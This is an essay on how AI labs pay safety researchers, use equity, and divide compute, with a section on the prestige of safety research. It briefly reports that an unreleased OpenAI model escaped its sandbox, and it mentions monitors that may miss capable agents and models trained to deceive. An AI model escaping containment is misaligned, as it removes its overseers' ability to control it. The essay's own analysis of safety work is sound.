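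A lab would have a stronger commercial reason to pay for safety if safety problems delayed its products. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an average of $5.6 billion a month. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, but the company won't release it until it passes a safety test. Each month of delay would cost $560 million in revenue, and a researcher who could solve the problem a month sooner might be worth a superstar's pay.

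Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models. If labs keep such promises, the market value of their best safety researchers should rise, because a lab that would release its models anyway has much less reason to pay a superstar to make them safe.

### How shares create a conflict of interest

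Safety staff are supposed to tell their employer when a model is too dangerous to train or release. If they own shares, that advice can cost them money. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, someone with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000, which is easy to ignore. At Anthropic's average holding of $44 million, the loss would be $440,000, roughly a year's salary for an alignment researcher there. A researcher might still recommend the delay, but would have a financial reason to hope it is unnecessary.

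Resigning becomes more expensive as the company grows, even if that growth is what worries the researcher. Suppose the $1 million grant that the OpenAI safety researcher received in March vests in 48 equal monthly parts. If the researcher resigned in November, after seven months, they would give up the other 41 parts, which were worth about $854,000 in March and $1.25 million in November.

Shares have the same drawbacks for capabilities staff, but the conflict of interest matters more in safety work because the company, and perhaps the public, relies on safety staff for independent judgement. One advantage of METR, an outside evaluator, having no shares to offer is that its pay doesn't give staff a stake in the companies whose models they test.

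### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

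The terms became public in May 2024 and caused an outcry. OpenAI then told current and former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed, which removed the threat to Kokotajlo's shares. The company also said it had never cancelled any. Even so, the threat could have kept people quiet, because former employees could not know whether OpenAI would carry it out.

That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any terms that could punish critics, such as a power to exclude them from tender offers. OpenAI repeated its promise not to cancel vested equity but didn't address tender offers.

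### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the leading labs were racing irresponsibly towards AI that could improve itself. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there four months and that employees' stock only began to vest after six. He therefore gave up all his Anthropic equity, whose value he didn't disclose, and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

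Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports that Coxon, a capabilities researcher, described three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic in his resignation post. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. His case shows that someone can resign before vesting, but not how many others would. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he risked less financially than a researcher whose entire savings were in unvested shares.

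Leaving before vesting makes a warning more credible. A critic who still holds millions of dollars in a company's shares has an interest in the company's success, while Coxon could no longer profit from Anthropic's success. Mills notes that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. They still gave up future pay, but that is a smaller sacrifice than losing the first grant entirely.

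Coxon didn't explain his colleagues' behaviour mainly by money. In his post, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Shares also don't stop everyone who stays from speaking out. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

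### Whether shares can also encourage safety

A reasonable argument for giving all employees shares is that capabilities researchers with large holdings then have a financial reason to listen when safety colleagues find problems with a model. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, and researchers who own shares would lose money. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first risk factor in the company's prospectus is that its models have behaved, and may again behave, in unintended or misaligned ways.

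The argument works best for accidents that would hurt the company while its staff still own shares. It works less well for the largest risks, because a shareholder can't lose more than the value of the shares. Suppose that waiting to release a model would certainly raise a $1 million holding to $1.2 million. Releasing it now has a 90% chance of raising the holding to $1.5 million and a 10% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company. The average result of releasing now is $1.35 million, so a shareholder who cared only about expected wealth would release it, regardless of the harm to everybody else.

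Shares can also pay for safety work later. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock the company created for other employees, which carries votes on a few matters but no right to profits. thezvi explains that the number of these votes depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. A $10 million gift would pay 25 researchers METR's midpoint salary for a year.

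This is a good reason to value equity, but it applies equally to a capabilities researcher who plans to donate. Planning to donate doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. Someone who has pledged 80% of their shares keeps only a fifth of any gain, but still wants the price to rise so that the charity receives more. A safety non-profit that expected such gifts would have the same interest in the share price. Selling vested shares and putting the money into something else would do more to reduce the conflict, and Anthropic's listing has made that easier. Unvested shares can't be sold, so resigning would still cost the researcher money.

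## How much computing power do safety researchers get?

Safety researchers get a small share of the computing power at Anthropic and OpenAI, judging by the available figures. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. At OpenAI, a team that seemed to have been promised 20% got far less, according to people who knew its work. But a small share of an enormous total can still be a lot of chips, and some safety research doesn't need many.

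### What compute lets a researcher find out

Unlike salary and shares, compute limits which questions a researcher can answer. Suppose someone has a new way of training models not to deceive their users. A single training run won't show whether it works, because results vary by chance from one run to the next. Comparing the new method with two older ones, on four sizes of model and with five repeats of each, takes 60 runs. A researcher who has enough compute for only 12 can try each method once at each size, but can't tell a real improvement from luck. Dropping the larger models would free up compute for some repeats, but would leave open whether the method works on models like the ones people use. Either choice makes the paper weaker and gives colleagues less reason to adopt the method.

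At OpenAI, researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and has had to rank about 300 internal projects, according to the listing for Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). So a safety researcher's access to compute there depends on what a few executives think of the project.

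Capabilities researchers depend on the same executives for compute, and they are sometimes refused it too. At OpenAI, researchers who didn't work on language models often got none, or too little to show whether an idea worked, according to people close to the company cited in The Irish Times. Staff on its video and image models felt neglected. Even Jerry Tworek, the vice-president of research who had led the work on reasoning, couldn't get the compute he repeatedly asked for, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*. He left in January 2026 after a standoff with the chief scientist, who thought OpenAI's existing approach was more promising.

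A refused request is therefore weak evidence that a lab treats safety worse than capabilities. The proportion of each group's requests that executives refuse, or the compute per researcher in each group, would be better evidence, but I know of no lab that publishes either. The available figures are shares of a total, though not always of the same total.

### Why the total has to be named

A lab uses its chips to train new models, run experiments, answer customers' questions and check those questions for misuse, and some chips are always idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of how a lab might report all this. The example lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and development (R&D), 4% for R&D that does little or nothing for capabilities, and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers.

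If we count the non-capabilities R&D as safety research, which is roughly what it is meant to be, the lab could describe its safety spending in at least three ways.

| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | R&D compute only | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |

All three figures are correct, and the highest is double the lowest. A lab that reported 4% one year and 8% the next might have changed only how it counts.

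"All compute" can mean the compute a developer uses or the compute it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the two because some developers rent most of the compute they use from other companies.

A share of computing power can also be measured against the total on a past date, which makes a large difference because the industry grows so fast. The capacity of AI chips from all the main designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. If a lab's capacity grew at that rate, a fifth of its capacity in one year would be 6% of its capacity a year later and less than 2% the year after that. OpenAI's best-known promise about safety was for a share of a past total.

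### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem, spread over four years. In May 2024 it dissolved the team, which had about 25 members left.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, according to about six people familiar with the team (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said each team had a compute budget that executives revised every quarter, and could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between revisions. Superalignment's budget was far below the promised level, and executives routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the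 refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

These sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements then put at risk. Some of them may also have resented the company's treatment of the team. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, made a similar complaint under his own name after resigning. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

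The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources said that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its share. If the five are right, the team lost compute partly because it had lost a powerful ally, and the loss would reflect office politics more than OpenAI's judgment of the research.

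In a 2026 profile of Altman, the New Yorker put the real share at 1–2%. The profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, so its evidence seems broader than Fortune's. If the figure refers to the same total as the pledge, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what it expected.

### Whether OpenAI broke the pledge

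OpenAI denies that it broke its promise. In the summer of 2024 it told US senators that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", over several years, and that the company was still keeping it. On this reading, executives could refuse Superalignment's requests for computing power without breaking the promise, as long as other safety teams received enough.

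The original announcement gives some support to both sides. OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of its secured compute "to this effort", which most readers took to mean the team's work. But it also said it expected many teams to contribute. The compute was for aligning superintelligent systems, which is narrower than all the company's safety work. Counting, say, a filter for abusive messages towards the 20% would be a very loose reading of the original wording.

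The team didn't know how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The table below applies each reading to an imaginary lab whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year. Each figure is a share of the lab's compute in that year, not of its compute when it made the promise.

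| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original total every year | 20% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 5% of the original total every year | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

By the fourth year, less than 1% of the lab's compute would satisfy any of the three readings, even though the pledge sounded like a fifth. OpenAI's percentages may be even lower, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

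The same arithmetic makes the New Yorker's figure harder to judge. If the 1–2% refers to OpenAI's compute in May 2024, and that compute had grown at the 3.3-fold rate since the pledge, the share equals about 3–5% of the July 2023 total. That is far short of 20%, but the upper end would be about enough for 5% a year.

I think there is good evidence that Superalignment received much less compute than its members and the public had reason to expect. The evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI didn't tell the senators how much compute its safety teams had received. But large experiments take months to plan, so a promise of compute is of little use to a research team that can't find out when the compute will come.

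### Anthropic's figures for July 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three measures that the company hopes will help the public follow AI development, including how it divides its compute. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, meaning tests of what models can and will do. The R&D total excludes compute used to serve customers.

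Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because when compute served safety and capabilities equally, it counted that compute as capabilities work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. This matters for mixed roles such as post-training. For example, if 6% of a lab's R&D compute went to safety and another 10% served both aims equally, splitting the mixed compute evenly would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%.

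A stricter definition of safety work would instead lower the amount of compute counted as safety. Dean and Larsen would count compute as capabilities work if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also improved safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, because they want a definition that companies can't escape by relabeling their work. Under such a rule, an alignment project that also made a model more useful might no longer count as safety.

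Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, which journalists have reported in conflicting ways. The Indian Express, Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* report that safety received 12% of the compute used for R&D that AI carried out or led. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work, whether for safety or not, used 12% of R&D compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* merges the two figures into a range of 6–12% for "safety monitoring", a misleading label because alignment and interpretability are research. The first account is more likely to be right, as three outlets agree on it.

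If so, safety makes up a larger share of the research led by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than of other research. For example, if AI-led work used a quarter of all R&D compute, safety's share of the other three quarters would be only 4%. Perhaps AI agents tend to lead smaller experiments, which are common in safety research, while people still direct the largest training runs.

Both figures cover a single week and come from the company itself. A big training run that week would have lowered the safety share, and a gap between runs would have raised it. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these. It also expects the numbers to change if the labs agree to slow down.

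### OpenAI's shift towards safety

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The next month Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had shifted 5–10% of its compute towards safety.

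Chen's figure describes a change, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a level. If safety previously had 2% of OpenAI's compute, a shift of 5–10 percentage points would bring it to 7–12%. The size of the gain also depends on whether the shift is measured against all of OpenAI's compute or only the part used for research. Chen had earlier told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times in February, that long-term research took up most of the company's compute. If research used 60% of it and the shift was 5–10% of research compute, safety gained 3–6% of the company's total. The shift may also be temporary, since chips freed by a pause in training are likely to be in demand again when training resumes.

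Some of the compute that OpenAI uses for safety doesn't directly help safety researchers. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. Monitoring may well prevent accidents, but alignment researchers can't run their experiments on the chips it uses. A lab that counted monitoring as safety compute could therefore report a large increase without paying for any more experiments.

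### How a constant share can hide a large rise

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips for research, always gives safety 6% of them, and expands 3.3-fold a year.

| | Research chips | Safety, at 6% | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 6,000 | 94,000 |
| Second year | 330,000 | 19,800 | 310,200 |
| Third year | 1,089,000 | 65,300 | 1,023,700 |

The safety teams' supply of chips grows almost elevenfold in two years, although their share stays at 6%. Even if their share fell by half, to 3%, they would have more than five times as many chips as they started with. So a falling share doesn't prove that safety researchers can do less.

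Whether they can do more also depends on the size of the team and the size of the models. If 60 researchers share the 6,000 chips in the first year and the team grows to 650 people by the third, each researcher has about 100 chips in both years. A researcher who has to retrain the lab's newest model may find that each experiment now takes eleven times as much compute, so the extra chips allow no extra experiments. A colleague who studies small networks could run far more experiments than before.

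Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when the world had the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That comes to between 2 million and 3 million H100s. Even 1% of OpenAI's share would be 20,000 to 30,000 H100s, many times what most researchers outside the labs could hope to use.

The 6% share can't reliably be used to estimate how much Anthropic will spend on compute for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute. Taking 6% of that would give $30 billion, but the 6% applies to R&D in one week of July, while the deals presumably also cover compute for customers and run for years.

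### Whether safety work needs as much compute

According to Infobae, Anthropic points out that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models. This is surely true of some safety research. Designing a test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon takes a lot of expert thought, but running the test takes far less compute than training the model. Safety researchers can also often try an idea on a small model first, whereas a lab has to train a flagship model at full size before selling it.

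A safety project can need little compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which Anthropic set nine Claude agents to work on an open-ended safety problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task was meant to measure. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. A hundred projects of that size would cost $1.8 million, compared with the tens of millions of dollars needed to train one frontier model.

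However, the same experiment is also a reason to expect safety research to need more compute in future. Qualified researchers are scarce, but where agents can do the research, a lab can get more of it by using more compute to run more agents. The $18,000 came to about $22 per hour of an agent's work, and a lab with enough chips could run thousands of agents at once. This would work best for problems where agents can measure their own progress, as these nine could, but they can't yet do that for much of alignment.

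A more familiar argument for giving safety researchers a lot of compute is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so a method that works on a small network could fail on those models. To check, researchers have to repeat at least the later stages of training on a large model, which requires the same machines their capabilities colleagues use. Control methods raise a similar problem, because a monitor that catches a weak agent may miss a clever one. Superalignment wanted to study future systems much more capable than those of 2023, which helps explain why it kept asking for more chips.

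A lab's safety researchers have too little compute if they keep having to scale down or drop promising experiments, whether their share is 2% or 20%. If the lab already funds nearly all of those experiments, doubling the share would achieve little. So I don't think safety work needs half of a lab's research compute, or that a 6% share is unfair just because it is small. According to Kahn's sources, Superalignment did have to scale down or drop experiments. Anthropic's figures don't show whether its safety teams have the same problem, because they leave out the experiments that researchers wanted to run and couldn't.

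### Safety research in universities

University researchers have much less compute than those in labs, whether they work on capabilities or safety. A university group with eight GPUs would take just over five days to run an experiment that needs 1,000 GPU-hours. One that needs 100,000 GPU-hours would take about 17 months, and the model it was studying would be obsolete by then. A lab that set aside 1,000 GPUs could finish the larger experiment in a little over four days.

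Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A university group can rent some of the rest if it has the money, but it has to compete with companies that expect to earn a return on the chips.

The shortage probably harms academic capabilities research more than academic safety research. A professor has almost no chance of training a better general model than the labs do, but can still make discoveries that apply more widely by studying how a small network represents ideas. Delaney and colleagues likewise consider interpretability well suited to universities. A modest research grant could also cover a project that costs $18,000, though a university team would have to pay a lab to use its agents.

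A safety researcher usually loses more compute by leaving a lab than by choosing safety over capabilities. As with the composition effect in pay, safety researchers will have less compute on average than capabilities researchers if a larger share of them work in universities and small non-profits. Someone who wants to test methods on frontier models therefore has a strong reason besides pay to join a lab or stay in one.

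### Proposals to fix the shares

Some researchers want labs to change how they divide their compute and to prove that they have done so. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that labs regularly report how much they use for capabilities research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) adds a cap on capabilities R&D, perhaps 15% of a lab's compute, mainly to slow AI development. The cap would not guarantee much for safety researchers. In a milder example from the same post, capabilities R&D falls from 64% to 19% of compute, but non-capabilities R&D rises only from 4% to 11%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A minimum share for safety would be more direct, and OpenAI's pledge was close to a voluntary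 one. A minimum would give labs a reason to relabel mixed work as safety, so it would need a strict definition of safety work as well as auditors. It would also need to be a share of the lab's current compute, since a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is now probably a tiny part of what it uses.

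## Does safety research carry less prestige among machine learning researchers?

Safety research is no longer a marginal subject at the main machine learning conferences. Its share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and most researchers who answer surveys want more of it. The safety label now seems to help a paper more often than it hurts. This evidence doesn't establish how much researchers respect colleagues who do safety work, and some of the topics closest to catastrophic risk still hardly appear at these conferences.

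### How researchers earn a reputation

Machine learning researchers build a reputation mainly through papers, and the papers that count most appear at annual conferences, not in journals. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Other researchers review each submission. An accepted paper helps its authors get a PhD, a job or a university post, and their reputation grows if later papers cite it. Each conference also gives prizes to a few papers.

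Researchers can also become well known for results. A new record on a famous benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, attracts attention from people who will never read the paper behind it. Helping to build a famous model improves a researcher's reputation even more. Some of the people Meta recruited in 2025 had become well known for working on ChatGPT or Gemini. A university post rewards a researcher's reputation and also adds to it, because professors have students, win grants and help choose the next professors.

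Both safety and capabilities researchers can gain prestige by publishing papers, but capabilities researchers have more chances to gain it by setting records or building famous models, because people notice a better model more than a prevented accident.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. Safety research here means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and excludes general work on making models reliable.

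| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety papers accounted for about 12% of the conferences' growth between 2023 and 2025. Safety also overtook AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy and had 1,213 papers in 2025. Almost all safety papers (97%) appeared at the machine learning and language conferences rather than at separate safety conferences.

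The language models saw only titles and abstracts, and they mislabelled some papers. One of the paper's authors reviewed the 131 cases where a second model disagreed with the first, and upheld the original label in 96. Errors on that scale could shift the yearly figures but would hardly produce a thirteenfold rise in share. The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Another team that classified papers from some of the same conferences used a broader safety category that included robustness and explainability.

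Safety's share of accepted papers also doesn't show how reviewers treat safety submissions, because it depends on how many were submitted. If safety made up 10% of submissions in 2025 and 6.4% of accepted papers, reviewers accepted safety papers at about two-thirds of the average rate. If it made up 5% of submissions, they accepted them at about 1.3 times the average rate.

Citations come closer to measuring esteem, but a simple count would overstate the esteem for safety work because the subject is growing so fast. The conferences accepted 2.2 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2024, compared with 1.4 times as many papers on everything else. If researchers mostly cite work on their own subject, a safety paper from 2024 would collect more citations than an equally good paper on another subject. A fair comparison would correct for that growth and for the age of each paper.

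Whether safety papers win a prize at a conference in a single year is weak evidence of their prestige, because conferences give so few prizes. Suppose a conference gives six prizes a year and 6% of its papers are about safety. If safety papers were as likely to win as any others, they would win about one prize every three years.

Faculty hiring is slow to reflect growth in safety research. Someone who began a PhD in 2023, just before the sharpest rise in safety papers, may not apply for a professorship until nearly 2030. University groups also lack the compute for some of the safety experiments that would make the strongest papers. Silva's figures show that safety researchers can publish at the main conferences. They don't cover citations, prizes, posts or grants, so they don't show whether a safety paper earns its author as much credit as a capabilities paper.

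Reviewers have at least become willing to accept papers that make very bleak arguments. ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. According to *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), the track's 2025 papers included one by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, who argued that humanity faces an existential risk from "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of society to AI. The acceptance of one such paper suggests that the subject is respectable enough to debate, but not that most researchers agree.

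### Which safety topics get published

Three topics make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted: interpretability (761), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398). Only 28 papers cover scheming and deception (14), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), control (two) or biological risk (one), although these topics concern the dangers that safety researchers most often give as the reason for their field.

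The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because Silva assigned each paper only one main topic and left out workshops and reports that labs publish themselves. A topic's count may also be low because few people submitted papers on it, not because reviewers dislike it. Still, a student who wants a conventional publication record will find far more examples to follow in interpretability than in control.

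Topics also depend on what companies want to fund. Delaney and colleagues found a similar concentration in their 80 company papers. Human feedback was the largest category, followed by interpretability with 24%, robustness with 13% and safety evaluations with 11%. The companies published one paper on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test remedies, and none on control or the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

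Since companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each topic might improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback helps with both reputation and usefulness. They thought companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or safety by design, which includes building systems that come with a formal proof of how they will behave. They expected all three to progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities stepped in.

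This analysis excluded the beliefs of staff and leaders, on the grounds that it was unclear how those beliefs would affect the choice of topics and that companies might become more driven by profit. That may have been a mistake for model organisms. Anthropic and OpenAI now advertise jobs that include work on them, and Google DeepMind does the same for control. The forecast looks better for interactions between AI systems. Only 19 of the papers in Silva's count are mainly about such interactions, though that count starts in 2020 and isn't limited to companies.

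So the leading labs can pay people to work on a topic that almost never appears at conferences. These researchers may be admired by the few hundred colleagues who read the labs' reports but unknown to everyone else.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the review, has since surveyed specialists to find out what they would fund. For *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 of them rated areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security, and 52 gave at least one area four points or more for both importance and tractability (the chance of making progress). Specialists are likely to think well of their own subject, so this is weak evidence of its reputation among other researchers.

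### What researchers say in surveys

In a 2016 survey, 47% of machine learning researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority than it did then. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question in autumn 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority. They wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. The question was "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", with five answers from "much less" to "much more".

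The wording may explain part of that rise. The 2016 definition limited safety research to work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Zhang and colleagues used a broader description, which included making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Few engineers would object to those goals. The description was so broad that 15% of respondents chose "very familiar", the answer for people who had worked on safety. A year later, safety papers in Silva's narrower sense made up only 0.5% of conference papers.

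The 2016 survey was the first in a series by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. The results of the 2024 round came out in September 2026, and 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

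| Answers collected | Survey | Want safety to have more priority or more research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts, first round | 47% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 68% |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts, fourth round | 72% |

For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If the people who didn't reply care less about safety, the published share who want more safety research is too high. For example, if only half of them want more, the share for everyone would be about 52%, a narrow majority.

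Portfolio also reports that the sample probably contains too few people from frontier labs, which publish less than they used to at the conferences AI Impacts drew on. In the 2019 survey, respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities, and their papers had less influence by a standard citation measure. These surveys may therefore capture the opinions of the most celebrated researchers least well. AI Impacts maintains that critics underrate its method because of misunderstandings.

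### Wanting more safety research and admiring it

A researcher may want more safety research without thinking highly of the people who do it, just as most people want more food inspectors but few consider the job prestigious. A researcher might even want more safety research because they think the existing work is poor. People can also admire pure mathematicians without feeling any need for more of them.

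The published results of these surveys don't show whether respondents respect safety researchers more or less than capabilities researchers. They cover how much priority safety should have, respondents' familiarity with the subject, the chance of a disaster and the best pace of development. The results of a survey of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026 don't show relative respect either. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, almost 40% of those researchers wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary halt.

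The 72% of researchers who want more safety work may also be thinking of something other than alignment. In the 2024 round, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers considered aligning AI with human values less important than the American public did.

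An experiment could measure esteem more directly. Researchers could rate the quality of the same abstract, with the work labelled "safety" for half of them and "robustness" for the other half. Another group could choose between two job candidates with equally good records, one in safety and one in capabilities. Both designs would avoid asking researchers outright whom they admire, a question people tend to answer with whatever seems respectable.

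### Reasons for lower prestige

Safety researchers often have trouble proving that their work succeeded. If a new training method raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 50% to 60%, anyone can check the result. But researchers can only test a method for controlling far more capable systems on today's weaker ones, and a sceptic can always reply that the two are too different.

Some of their results also stay secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing work on robustness might teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard, and that publishing a method that makes models both safer and more capable might help a competitor. Capabilities researchers keep secrets too, but they can at least point future employers to the finished model, whereas a safety researcher with an unpublished method has no paper or product to show.

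Doubts about rigour may do more damage to safety research's prestige. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a plan to check a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers for five signs of good practice. It reports that in a pilot, none of the papers had results that anyone had independently verified. Alignment researchers were consistently good at admitting the limits of their work but rarely expressed their uncertainty in a structured form. The pilot included no capabilities papers, so it can't show that alignment research is less rigorous than capabilities research. Independent checks of results from large training runs are presumably rare too, given the cost.

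Critics from AI ethics object instead to what safety research leaves out. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements and about 1% study people. Only 11% mention any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Silva attributes these gaps to a definition of safety that excludes harms already happening. Researchers who accept that criticism may think less of the field, but the same paper describes safety as the dominant way of judging AI and ethics as the field it has pushed aside, so the criticism is probably not a sign that safety has low prestige.

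### Why researchers may want the safety label

Companies see some value in the safety label. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to help a company attract the best staff and the most customers. The label might also help an individual researcher with funders who support only safety work, or with colleagues who want to feel that their work does some good.

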